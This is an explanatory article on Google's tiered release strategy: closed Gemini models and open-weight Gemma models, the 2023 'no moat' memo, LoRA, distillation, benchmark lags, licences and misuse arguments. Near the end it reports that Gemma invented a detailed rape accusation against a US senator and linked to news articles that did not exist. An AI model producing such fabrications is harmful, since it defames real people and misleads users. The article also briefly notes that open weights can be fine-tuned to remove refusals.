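# Google's closed Gemini models and open Gemma models

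## The 2023 "no moat" memo and Google's turn to open weights

Gemini and Gemma are two families of AI models from Google DeepMind. Gemini is the stronger family, and outsiders can use it only through Google's own products or by paying for access. Gemma models are smaller, and since February 2024 anyone has been able to download them, change them and run them on their own machines. Publishing smaller models while keeping the strongest ones closed is called tiered release.

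According to the catch-up thesis, AI labs release open models mainly when they are behind, and stop once they lead. Google is a good test of this thesis because it has held several different ranks among AI labs since 2024. Earlier, in the spring of 2023, a Google engineer wrote an internal memo urging the company to publish small models. The first Gemma release followed about ten months later.

### Weights, fine-tuning and Google's earlier habits

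A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. A fairly short program uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking its maker. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The memo calls such models "open source", as many people do. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders send it text through an app or a paid interface and get text back.

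People who alter a model mostly do it by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. The expensive stage is the earlier one, pretraining, in which a developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning it on example conversations turns it into something like a chatbot. Much of the memo is about how cheap fine-tuning had become.

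Google released the weights of its early language models BERT (2018), which analyses text, and T5 (2019), which can also write it. It then stopped releasing the weights of its largest models, including LaMDA, a conversational model announced in 2021, and PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model announced in 2022. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of the field, lists PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3 among the models unavailable to the public. Before the memo, Google was still releasing the weights of smaller models, though it had no brand name for them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) names FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google had tuned to follow instructions, as one of the two leading examples of open models at the time.

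### What the memo argued

Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, wrote the memo. *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) reported that he posted it on an internal system in early April 2023 and that colleagues shared it thousands of times. An anonymous person then put it on a public Discord server. On 4 May the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it. A Google spokesman confirmed that someone at the company had written it, according to TechCentral. The published version ends with a timeline that runs to 15 April, so Sernau either kept adding to the memo after he first posted it or posted it later than the press reported.

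The term "moat" comes from Warren Buffett, who compared a good business to a castle that needs a moat to keep competitors out (Fortune, 2023). Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had one, and that while the two companies watched each other, researchers and hobbyists working on open models were overtaking both.

His argument starts with the leak of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta announced them on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later the weights leaked online, giving hobbyists a better base model than any they had had before. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, and that the 65-billion-parameter version was competitive with PaLM.

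Developments followed quickly, and the memo's timeline lists them almost day by day. On 12 March somebody got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, but too slowly to be useful. The next day Stanford released Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a programmer named Eric Wang published code that did the same training within hours on a single consumer graphics card. By 18 March LLaMA ran at a practical speed on a MacBook. Later projects reported training costs of $100 or $300. Sernau wrote that outsiders with $100 and 13 billion parameters were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

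The technique behind those prices was already two years old. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had introduced low-rank adaptation at Microsoft. A model keeps its weights in large tables, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry in them, and the training software has to hold several extra numbers in memory for each entry it adjusts. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. They therefore froze the original matrix W₀ and added a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

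W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 entries. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, their product has the same shape as W₀, but together they have only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries. Training adjusts only these, which is 256 times fewer numbers than W₀ contains. The 8 is the rank of the correction, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same rank and width as its example.

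The reduction was even larger on GPT-3, because Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and corrected only some of the matrices. The file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory needed for training fell much less, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the frozen model must still be loaded. LoRA makes a large model easier to fine-tune but no smaller, so LLaMA's small size mattered as much as the technique did.

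People could also share the corrections without sharing Meta's model, because the files are small and contain none of the original weights. Sernau saw that improvements could accumulate as one person added instruction-following, the next added dialogue, and a third added the use of tools, whereas a company that trains a new giant model from scratch discards them all. He noted that a sum of low-rank corrections need not itself be low-rank. He was right, since 512 separate rank-8 corrections are enough, in principle, to produce any change in a matrix 4,096 wide. But this shows only what the corrections can represent, not whether cheap training on small data sets would find the changes that make a model more knowledgeable. Sernau's only evidence on that question was the projects in his timeline.

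Sernau argued that nobody would pay for a restricted model once a free, unrestricted one was comparable in quality. He also argued that secrecy would not protect Google, because its researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking what they knew with them. He considered Meta the one clear winner. Most of the outside work used Meta's architecture, so Meta could put the results straight into its own products and had in effect acquired "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Google had previously profited in the same way from its Chrome browser and Android phone system.

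Sernau argued that Google should make it easier for outside developers to connect their work to its own, take small models seriously, and accept "some uncomfortable steps, like publishing the model weights for small ULM variants". (ULM was an internal label for Google language models.) He did not ask Google to publish its largest models. He admitted that releasing the small ones meant giving up some control over how people used them, but he thought Google had little real control by then because anyone with bad intentions could get a free model elsewhere.

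### How good the evidence was

Sernau based his claim that open models had nearly caught up on three chatbots from March and April 2023. Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, had reached "parity" with Google's Bard in a comparison judged by GPT-4, another language model. Sernau himself called this method suspect. Berkeley's Koala team had asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's, and in more than half of the cases they either preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau put this under a heading to the effect that real humans could not tell the two apart. The figure supports a weaker claim, because it counts every tie in Koala's favour. Open Assistant came closest, with 48.3% of preferences against 51.7% for ChatGPT.

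All three measure which answer somebody liked better. Within weeks, Gudibande and colleagues showed that such measures can be badly misleading. The eight researchers included all seven people who had built Koala. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens (pieces of words) of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the resulting models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends.

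Tests with right and wrong answers gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before any imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had picked up ChatGPT's manner. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, but the facts in them got no better, and crowd workers in a hurry do not check facts. Narrow imitation did work, and the same model's score rose to 27 when the team trained it on ChatGPT's answers to just this type of factual question. Larger base models also did better overall, which led Gudibande and colleagues to conclude that the gap lay in pretraining, the expensive stage. On their account, a company that can open up a lead with data, computing power or better algorithms does have a moat.

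The paper rebuts only part of the memo. It tests copying from ChatGPT, the method used for Vicuna and much of Koala, but not Open Assistant's approach, in which volunteers wrote the training conversations. The team also tried only simple ways of collecting data and left out reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its answers. One of their conclusions supports Sernau: if two groups have equally good base models, either can cheaply reproduce the behaviour of the other's chatbot. Open developers would then depend on someone with a lot of money continuing to give away good base models.

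Outside Google, many readers took the memo more as a sign of trouble at the company than as an argument. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, saw "internal panic" in it. Google's management did not reply until July, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave an interview to The Verge's podcast Decoder, published as *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023). Roth's *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real* reported that Hassabis believed the memo was real and disagreed with its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail. He cited Google's record of breakthroughs and the recent merger of its two AI laboratories, and said he would bet on more breakthroughs. He did not answer Sernau's points about cost and price.

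### The predictions against late 2026

Sernau expected open models to eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance, and did not think Google could catch up with them. By December 2026 open models had come close to the best closed models without passing them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The true gap may be larger, since labs can have stronger models that they have not released.

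Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general capability over the first part of 2026. Epoch's figure for cybersecurity was six to seven months, as Barry reported in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model in that field was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, which suggests that public scores make open models look somewhat better than they are.

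It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, which had also published the memo, argues that it is. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models have taken about half as long each time to match the closed model that opened the era: 8.5 months in the second and 4.8 in the third. But closed labs release better models in the meantime, leaving open models in what Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls "perpetual catch-up". Measured against the best closed model of the day, the lag has risen and fallen with no clear trend. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 on its release in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

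Sernau's forecast looks better when judged against Google alone. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October 2026, twelve days before its weights were public, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53.

The open models that got this far, however, differ from the ones Sernau had in mind. He expected many people with laptops and $100 each to outpace the big companies, and he wrote that giant models were slowing Google down. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page, about five times as many as PaLM and more than 200 times as many as the LLaMA model behind Vicuna. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes. Moonshot did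 reuse an existing base, as Sernau recommended, and put its effort into further training. But that training was a large industrial job. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it included substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor had, run jointly across hundreds of kinds of task. Open models came near the frontier when well-funded companies trained very large ones and gave away the weights, so Gudibande and colleagues were closer to right than Sernau on this point.

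People have also kept paying for closed models. Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, had annualised revenue of more than $65 billion by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Sernau had said that customers would refuse to pay once free models were *comparable in quality*, and one could argue that they are not yet comparable, though that is becoming harder to defend. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests. They still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it and partly because benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. Sernau was closer to being right about price. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, and Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing 40 trillion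 tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's paid interface had handled at the end of March.

Meta's advantage from owning the ecosystem did not last, at least at the top of the rankings. In Raschka's comparison, the leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, and the overall leader is Chinese. The reasoning still appeals to newcomers. Three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines and help Moonshot compete with American labs that keep their weights private. A challenger with good researchers and too few chips has an obvious reason to open its models, and the catch-up thesis generalises from such cases.

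Google's position in 2023 was different because it had chips, customers and a large closed model of its own. Gemma still matches Sernau's advice, including the restriction to small models. No known source shows that the memo caused Gemma's release. The head of Google DeepMind had publicly disagreed with the memo seven months before the first release. Google had also been publishing small models since BERT, and anyone at the company could see without the memo how many developers were building on LLaMA.

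## Which models Google opens and how far they trail Gemini

Google released the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024 and has released three more generations since. In the table, a size of 7B means 7 billion parameters.

| Generation | Sizes | Licence | Strongest Gemini at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, February 2024 | 2B, 7B | Google's own terms | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| Gemma 2, June 2024 | 2B (added in July), 9B, 27B | Google's own terms | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
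| Gemma 3, March 2025 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Google's own terms | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B; 12B added in June | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |

The sizes come from four technical reports by the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind: *Gemma* (2024), *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The last column involves some judgement. Ultra was the largest of the three original Gemini models described in *Gemini* (2023). Google had announced Gemini 1.5 Pro six days before the first Gemma, but only selected testers could use it. Gemini 2.0 Pro was the top Gemini model when Gemma 3 came out, but Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro thirteen days later and it took the top place. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview topped a general index of model ability, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

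In the Gemma 4 row, the E in E2B stands for "effective". The model has about 5 billion parameters, but nearly half are in lookup tables that a phone doesn't need to keep in its fastest memory. The 26B-A4B model is a mixture of experts, which contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. A computer has to store all 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which makes the model fast.

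Google has released no general-purpose open generation newer than Gemma 4. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented the 12B model, released on 3 June 2026, as a model for laptops. In late November the official documentation, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026), still listed Gemma 4 as the current family. The newest addition is CellGemma, a specialised model that predicts how cells respond to drugs. It is built on Gemma 4, as Razzaq (2026) reported at the start of December in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*. By then Google had been selling Gemini 4 for more than a month.

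### From Google's own terms to Apache 2.0

Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own contract, the Gemma Terms of Use. Users could run the models, modify them and build commercial products on them, but they had to follow Google's Prohibited Use Policy, which banned illegal activity, deception and sexually explicit content, among other things. Anyone who distributed Gemma or a modified version of it had to bind recipients to the same restrictions. The terms also covered models that contained none of Gemma's weights if they were trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly, because these counted as derivatives.

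Google also reserved the right to restrict the use of Gemma, "remotely or otherwise", if it reasonably believed someone was breaking the terms. It had no technical way to disable a copy on someone else's computer, but a company planning a product around Gemma had to consider what would happen if Google invoked the clause.

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence from 2004. It lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work, and offer a changed version under different terms. People who redistribute it must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also covers the contributors' relevant patents, but anyone who sues for patent infringement over the work loses those patent rights. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, and Google cannot revoke it for people who comply with it. *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on Google's open-source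 blog, presented the change to Apache 2.0 as a way to spare developers "prescriptive terms of service".

### What Google keeps back

Neither licence requires Google to publish what went into the models. The Gemma Team has described its training data only in general terms, such as web documents, code and images, and has released none of it. The team gave token counts for the first three generations: 6 trillion for the largest Gemma 1 model, 13 trillion for Gemma 2 and 14 trillion for Gemma 3, including images. For Gemma 4 it gave a cutoff date of January 2025 but no total. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for Gemma 4 31B lists the labelling method for the training data as "Undisclosed".

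Google also withholds larger models that it used to train the small ones. These include the teacher models used in distillation and the reward model for Gemma 2, which scored the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning and was about ten times the size of the model being trained.

### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining a model reads a passage, gives a probability to every token that might come next, and learns from the single token that did. The Gemma Team gave the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 more to learn from. A larger model, the teacher, read the same passage, and the smaller model, the student, had to reproduce the teacher's whole list of probabilities. At each position in the text, training adjusted the student's weights to reduce this loss:

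loss = Σₓ −P_T(x | x_c) log P_S(x | x_c)

Here x_c is the text so far, and x ranges over the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. P_T is the teacher's probability for a token and P_S is the student's.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the" and only three words can follow. The teacher gives "glass" a probability of 0.7, "bowl" 0.2 and "jug" 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is:

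−0.7 log 0.5 − 0.2 log 0.3 − 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.485 + 0.241 + 0.161 = 0.887

The loss cannot reach zero, because the teacher assigns probability to more than one outcome. Its minimum is 0.802, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. This student's loss is 0.085 above that minimum.

Distillation gives the student steadier corrections than ordinary training does. Training moves the student's raw score for each word in proportion to the difference between the target probability and the student's own. With the teacher's probabilities as the target, "glass" goes up by 0.2 and the other two words go down by 0.1 each. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the word in the text and 0 for the rest. If that word is "jug", then "jug" goes up by 0.8 and "glass" goes down by 0.5, although "glass" was the better guess. If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, these corrections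 would average out over thousands of similar sentences to exactly the correction that distillation gives at once. The Gemma Team therefore described distillation as a way to simulate training on more text than exists.

To test distillation, the team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the model trained from scratch averaged 60.3. Distillation also helped smaller models, lowering perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between) from 23 to 21 at 200 million parameters and from 17 to 15 at one billion.

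The comparison used the same amount of text for both models, but the distilled model took about twice as much computing. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token and running a finished model takes two, so running a 7B teacher takes slightly more computing than training a 2B student. The extra computing may be worthwhile for a company that already owns the teacher and wants the best possible small model. The experiment does not show that distillation reaches a given score with the least computing.

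### Who the teacher was

None of the four reports names Gemini as Gemma's teacher. Gemma 1 had no such teacher, although the team used a larger, unnamed model to judge sample answers when choosing the fine-tuning data.

The Gemma 2 team described the teacher model only as "a large language model". It said it chose the sizes in its experiment to resemble "our target distillation from 27B to 9B", and it trained the 27B model from scratch. The 9B model's teacher may therefore have been the 27B Gemma that Google published alongside it, or an unpublished model of the same size.

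The Gemma 3 team used distillation to train all four sizes, including the 27B. The team did not identify the teacher, which was presumably larger than any published Gemma. It reported that a small teacher works better in short training runs and a large one in long runs, which would favour a large teacher for models trained on trillions of tokens. To save work, Gemma 3 learned from a sample of 256 tokens at each position instead of the whole vocabulary. The Gemma 4 report gives little detail about distillation. It describes pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's and does not name a teacher.

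Some indirect evidence suggests that the teacher was a Gemini model. Gemma 3 divides text into tokens the same way as Gemini 2.0, and Gemma 4 the same way as Gemini 2.5. This kind of distillation is simplest when teacher and student share a vocabulary, but an internal model that Google never released could share it too. If the teacher was a Gemini model, some lag is unavoidable, because distillation cannot begin until the teacher exists.

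### Measuring the lag

Gemma 1 was too far behind Gemini for a useful estimate of the lag in time. Its 7B model scored 64.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Gemini Ultra had already passed the human expert level of 89.8, though with more elaborate prompting.

The Gemma Team called Gemma 3 27B "comparable to Gemini-1.5-Pro across benchmarks". Google released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025, almost 13 months after it announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024. However, Google improved Gemini 1.5 Pro several times without changing its name. The team cites a figure for it from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That figure is for version 002, which came out on 24 September 2024, less than six months before Gemma 3.

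It also matters which test one looks at. These are some of the scores in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 89.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| Bird-SQL (database queries) | 54.4 | 54.4 | 59.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 67.5 | 75.8 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 59.1 | 64.7 |
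| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10.0 | 24.9 | 44.3 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 1338 | 1302 | 1380 |

On mathematics, Gemma 3 was ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro and close to a Gemini model then five weeks old. On MMLU-Pro it was level with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper version, which scored 67.3. On factual questions it was far behind Pro. Across the ten standard tests in the report, it beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on two, tied on one and lost on seven, so "comparable" overstated its performance. The gap between its mathematics and factual results is unsurprising, because a small model can learn a procedure through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers, which the team used, but storing facts takes up room in its weights.

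The Gemma 4 report has no Gemini scores, but two of its tests also appear in the table above. Gemma 4 31B scored 85.2 on MMLU-Pro and 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, well above Gemini 2.0 Pro on both. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro on 5 February 2025, just under 14 months before Gemma 4, so Gemma trailed Gemini by less than 14 months on these tests. The comparison somewhat favors Gemma, because Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers and Gemini 2.0 Pro did not.

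Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, also reasons before answering and is a closer match. At launch, Google reported scores of 84.0 on GPQA Diamond and 18.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3 and 19.5. On these scores, Gemma trailed Gemini by a year and eight days, about three times Epoch AI's industry-wide average of four months.

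Independent ratings of both families support the same conclusion, but less precisely. Arena scores from different years are not directly comparable, since Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 1338 in March 2025 to 1366 in June 2026 without any change to the model. But the model can still link the two dates. It was 42 points below Gemini 2.0 Pro in March 2025 and 85 points below Gemma 4 31B in June 2026. If those differences are stable, Gemma 4 31B is 43 points above Gemini 2.0 Pro, enough for voters to prefer it about 56% of the time. This again puts the lag below 14 months, though Arena measures what people like, as did the comparisons that made the imitation models of 2023 look better than they were.

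The Artificial Analysis index combines many tests into one score, and the firm has changed the tests between versions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B 39 points, compared with 10 for Gemma 3 27B. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* uses a later version, which includes tasks from professional jobs (GDPval-AA), and gives the same model 15 points, half as many as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* gives it 4 points, with no obvious version number. Subtracting Gemma's 39 points in April from the 53 that Gemini 4 Argon received in October therefore would not measure the gap between them.

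These lags are measured on the day of a Gemma release, when they are smallest. Google then improves Gemini every few months while the open model stays the same. The wait between Gemma generations has also grown, from four months to more than eight and then to almost thirteen. On science questions, the best Gemma in December 2026 was still roughly at the level Gemini had reached more than 20 months earlier.

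### The size ceiling

Google's largest open model grew from 7B parameters in the first Gemma generation to 27B in the second. It stayed at 27B for Gemma 3 and reached only 31B with Gemma 4. Other companies have published far larger open models. The Gemma Team listed some open models from the Arena ranking of 19 June 2026. Seven of them ranked above Gemma 4 31B, and the smallest of those seven had 744B parameters.

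Google ties the limit to hardware. In its launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, Google says the 26B and 31B models fit on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The uncompressed 31B model needs 64 gigabytes. A compressed version needs about 19 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card, and the compressed E2B model needs less than one.

Google can keep its open models small and still release much stronger ones. Between June 2024 and April 2026, the largest Gemma grew by about 15%, while its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 34.3 to 84.3. Even E2B, at 43.4, slightly outscored Gemma 3 27B. Judging how much Google is giving away therefore requires looking at test scores as well as parameter counts.

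### The reported 124B model

Some users believe that Google built a much larger Gemma 4 model and decided not to release it. The story comes from an anonymous post on the Hugging Face page for Google's 26B model. According to the post, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, mentioned a 124-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on X, the mention disappeared almost immediately, and Google's press staff said the number should have been 26 billion. The user linked to an archived copy of Dean's message. No known reliable source confirms this account, and the Gemma 4 report lists no such model.

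The user also cited the 26B model's 128 experts as evidence, arguing that this was too many for a model its size and that experts of a more typical size would bring the total to 124 billion parameters. This is weak evidence, because Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released a year earlier, also has 128 experts and only about 30 billion parameters.

If the model exists, Google's reason for holding it back is unknown. The post hints that Google wanted people who need a larger model to pay for Gemini. The model might equally have been unfinished, or have performed too poorly to justify its size. Google may also have held it back because of the hardware it needs. A model with 124 billion parameters would take up about 248 gigabytes uncompressed, which is more than three H100s can hold, and about 77 gigabytes at the compression Google uses for the 31B. The compressed version would barely fit on one H100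 and would not fit on an ordinary gaming card.

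## The reasons for opening small models and keeping large ones closed

Google has explained the split between Gemma and Gemini piecemeal, over more than two years. Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, the start-up investor's interview with the head of Google DeepMind, contains the fullest account. It was published on 29 April 2026, four weeks after Gemma 4. Hassabis gave three reasons in a single answer: nobody has the computing power for two top models, Google can't keep a model secret once it is on people's phones, and there ought to be Western open models. He did not mention misuse in that answer, though he had stressed it in 2024, and his only comment on business was that the arrangement suited Google strategically.

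### Computing power

Hassabis said that no company has enough spare computing power to make two maximum-size frontier models with different attributes. Training takes more computing power as the number of parameters and the amount of text grow, so a second model as large as Gemini would need roughly as much as the first and would compete with it for chips and researchers. Gemma needs far less. Training Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the rule of six operations per parameter for each token and not counting those used to run its teacher model. A model ten times the size would need ten times as many operations for the same text.

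This is a good reason not to build a separate open frontier model, but it doesn't justify keeping Gemini closed, because Google has already paid to train Gemini and could publish the weights at almost no cost. The argument works only if an open frontier model would have to differ from Gemini. Hassabis seems to have assumed that it would, but he didn't say how.

### Models on phones and glasses

A phone that runs a model offline has to store the model's weights. Google can encrypt them, but the phone must decrypt them to run the model, so one skilled person with a phone can extract the weights and publish them. Hassabis therefore reasoned that the models Google wants for Android, glasses and robots "might as well be actually fully open". Google would probably be unable to keep the weights secret anyway, and opening the models lets outside developers improve them and build things for them.

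Google did not always act on this reasoning. It put a small model called Gemini Nano on its Pixel phones in December 2023 without publishing the weights. Hassabis described the current policy as a decision "for now" and limited it to the "nano size level".

That reason applies to Gemma 4's E2B and E4B models, and arguably to the 12B model for laptops. It does not apply to the 26B and 31B models, which Google could have kept on its own servers. Google also markets the smaller and larger models for different uses. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) recommended E2B for edge tasks and the 31B model for "complex enterprise orchestration".

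### Misuse and the one-way door

In a 2024 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis called open release a "one-way door". If people misuse a closed model, its owner can block their accounts, filter their requests or switch the model off. Once the weights are published, the owner can't do any of this to copies on other people's computers. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

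Hassabis suggested, as a compromise, that labs openly release only models about a year behind the frontier, and he expected Google DeepMind to do roughly that. During that year the lab could watch how people used and abused a closed model of similar ability, and still withdraw it if necessary. He thought openness was safe enough at the time but could become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems acted more independently. The first two of those years have now passed. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told Axios that Google strongly supported open source, but he also asked how anyone could stop bad actors from using general-purpose technology for harm.

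Gemma 4 trailed Gemini by about a year on the tests that allow a comparison, but this is weak evidence of a safety policy, because small models made by distillation would lag anyway. In the April interview, Hassabis described the delay as a matter of engineering. According to the transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he said that a frontier model's abilities appear in tiny, almost phone-sized models six months to a year later. He has since handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message from Pichai and Hassabis to employees. A fixed delay is also a crude safeguard, since it protects people only if the frontier models of a year ago were not yet dangerous.

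Google's more direct safeguard is testing before release. In *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), published with the first Gemma, two Google managers wrote that the company had held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models because Google had fewer ways to limit harm after release. The Gemma Team's first report, also from 2024, acknowledged that the release was irreversible. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself without help. The team's Gemma 3 report judged the models' knowledge of these weapons to be low, based mainly on multiple-choice questions.

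Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, is aimed at more capable models. It sets out levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm, and calls for stronger protection against theft of the weights as models reach those levels. Publishing the weights would defeat this protection, so the framework in effect rules out open release for models that need it.

In 2024 Google's safeguards for Gemma included users' agreement to avoid harmful uses. The Decoder reported that Google also told a US government agency that year that openness was a spectrum, with Gemma's free weights and restrictive licence between the extremes. Gemma 4's Apache licence has no such restrictions. The restrictions would not have stopped a determined criminal, but without them Google relies more heavily on what it does before release. Google (2026) said its AI governance extended to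 monitoring and remediation after launch, but it can do little of either for a model running on someone else's computer.

### The withdrawal from AI Studio

Google learned in autumn 2025 how much of a Gemma release it could undo. On 31 October, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* (2025) reports that she wrote that Gemma, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, had made up a detailed story and linked to news articles that did not exist. Whitwam's *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (2025) reports that within hours Google announced it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models.

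Google said that AI Studio was a tool for developers and that it had never meant the public to ask Gemma factual questions. Gemma was bad at such questions and had scored low on them in Google's own tests.

Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and anyone could still download it. VentureBeat advised businesses to save their work, since a software owner can cut off anyone without a local copy at any time. Blackburn saw the local copies as the problem. She wanted companies to shut models down until they could control them, and on 21 November she wrote again to complain that Google had not meaningfully responded, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). Google could have shut down every copy on its own servers, but it had no way to reach downloaded copies, which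 could go on producing the same false accusation. Google would be just as unable to recall a model that could help make a biological weapon, a far greater harm than a false accusation.

### When other companies publish comparable models

Keeping weights secret protects the public only if people cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. The Next Web argued in July 2026 that restricting one kind of capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. Google made a similar argument in the first Gemma report, which justified publication partly because larger, more capable models were already available, so Gemma would add almost nothing to the overall risk.

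By November 2026 the same reasoning applied to Gemini, because Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Argon.

Releasing an open model can add risk even when other labs have already released models with similar overall scores. Models with equal overall scores may not be equally dangerous, and open models trail closed ones by more in cybersecurity than in general ability. Each release also gives attackers another model to choose from, perhaps one better suited to their particular task. If every lab justified its own release by pointing to another lab's, the least careful lab would set the standard for all of them.

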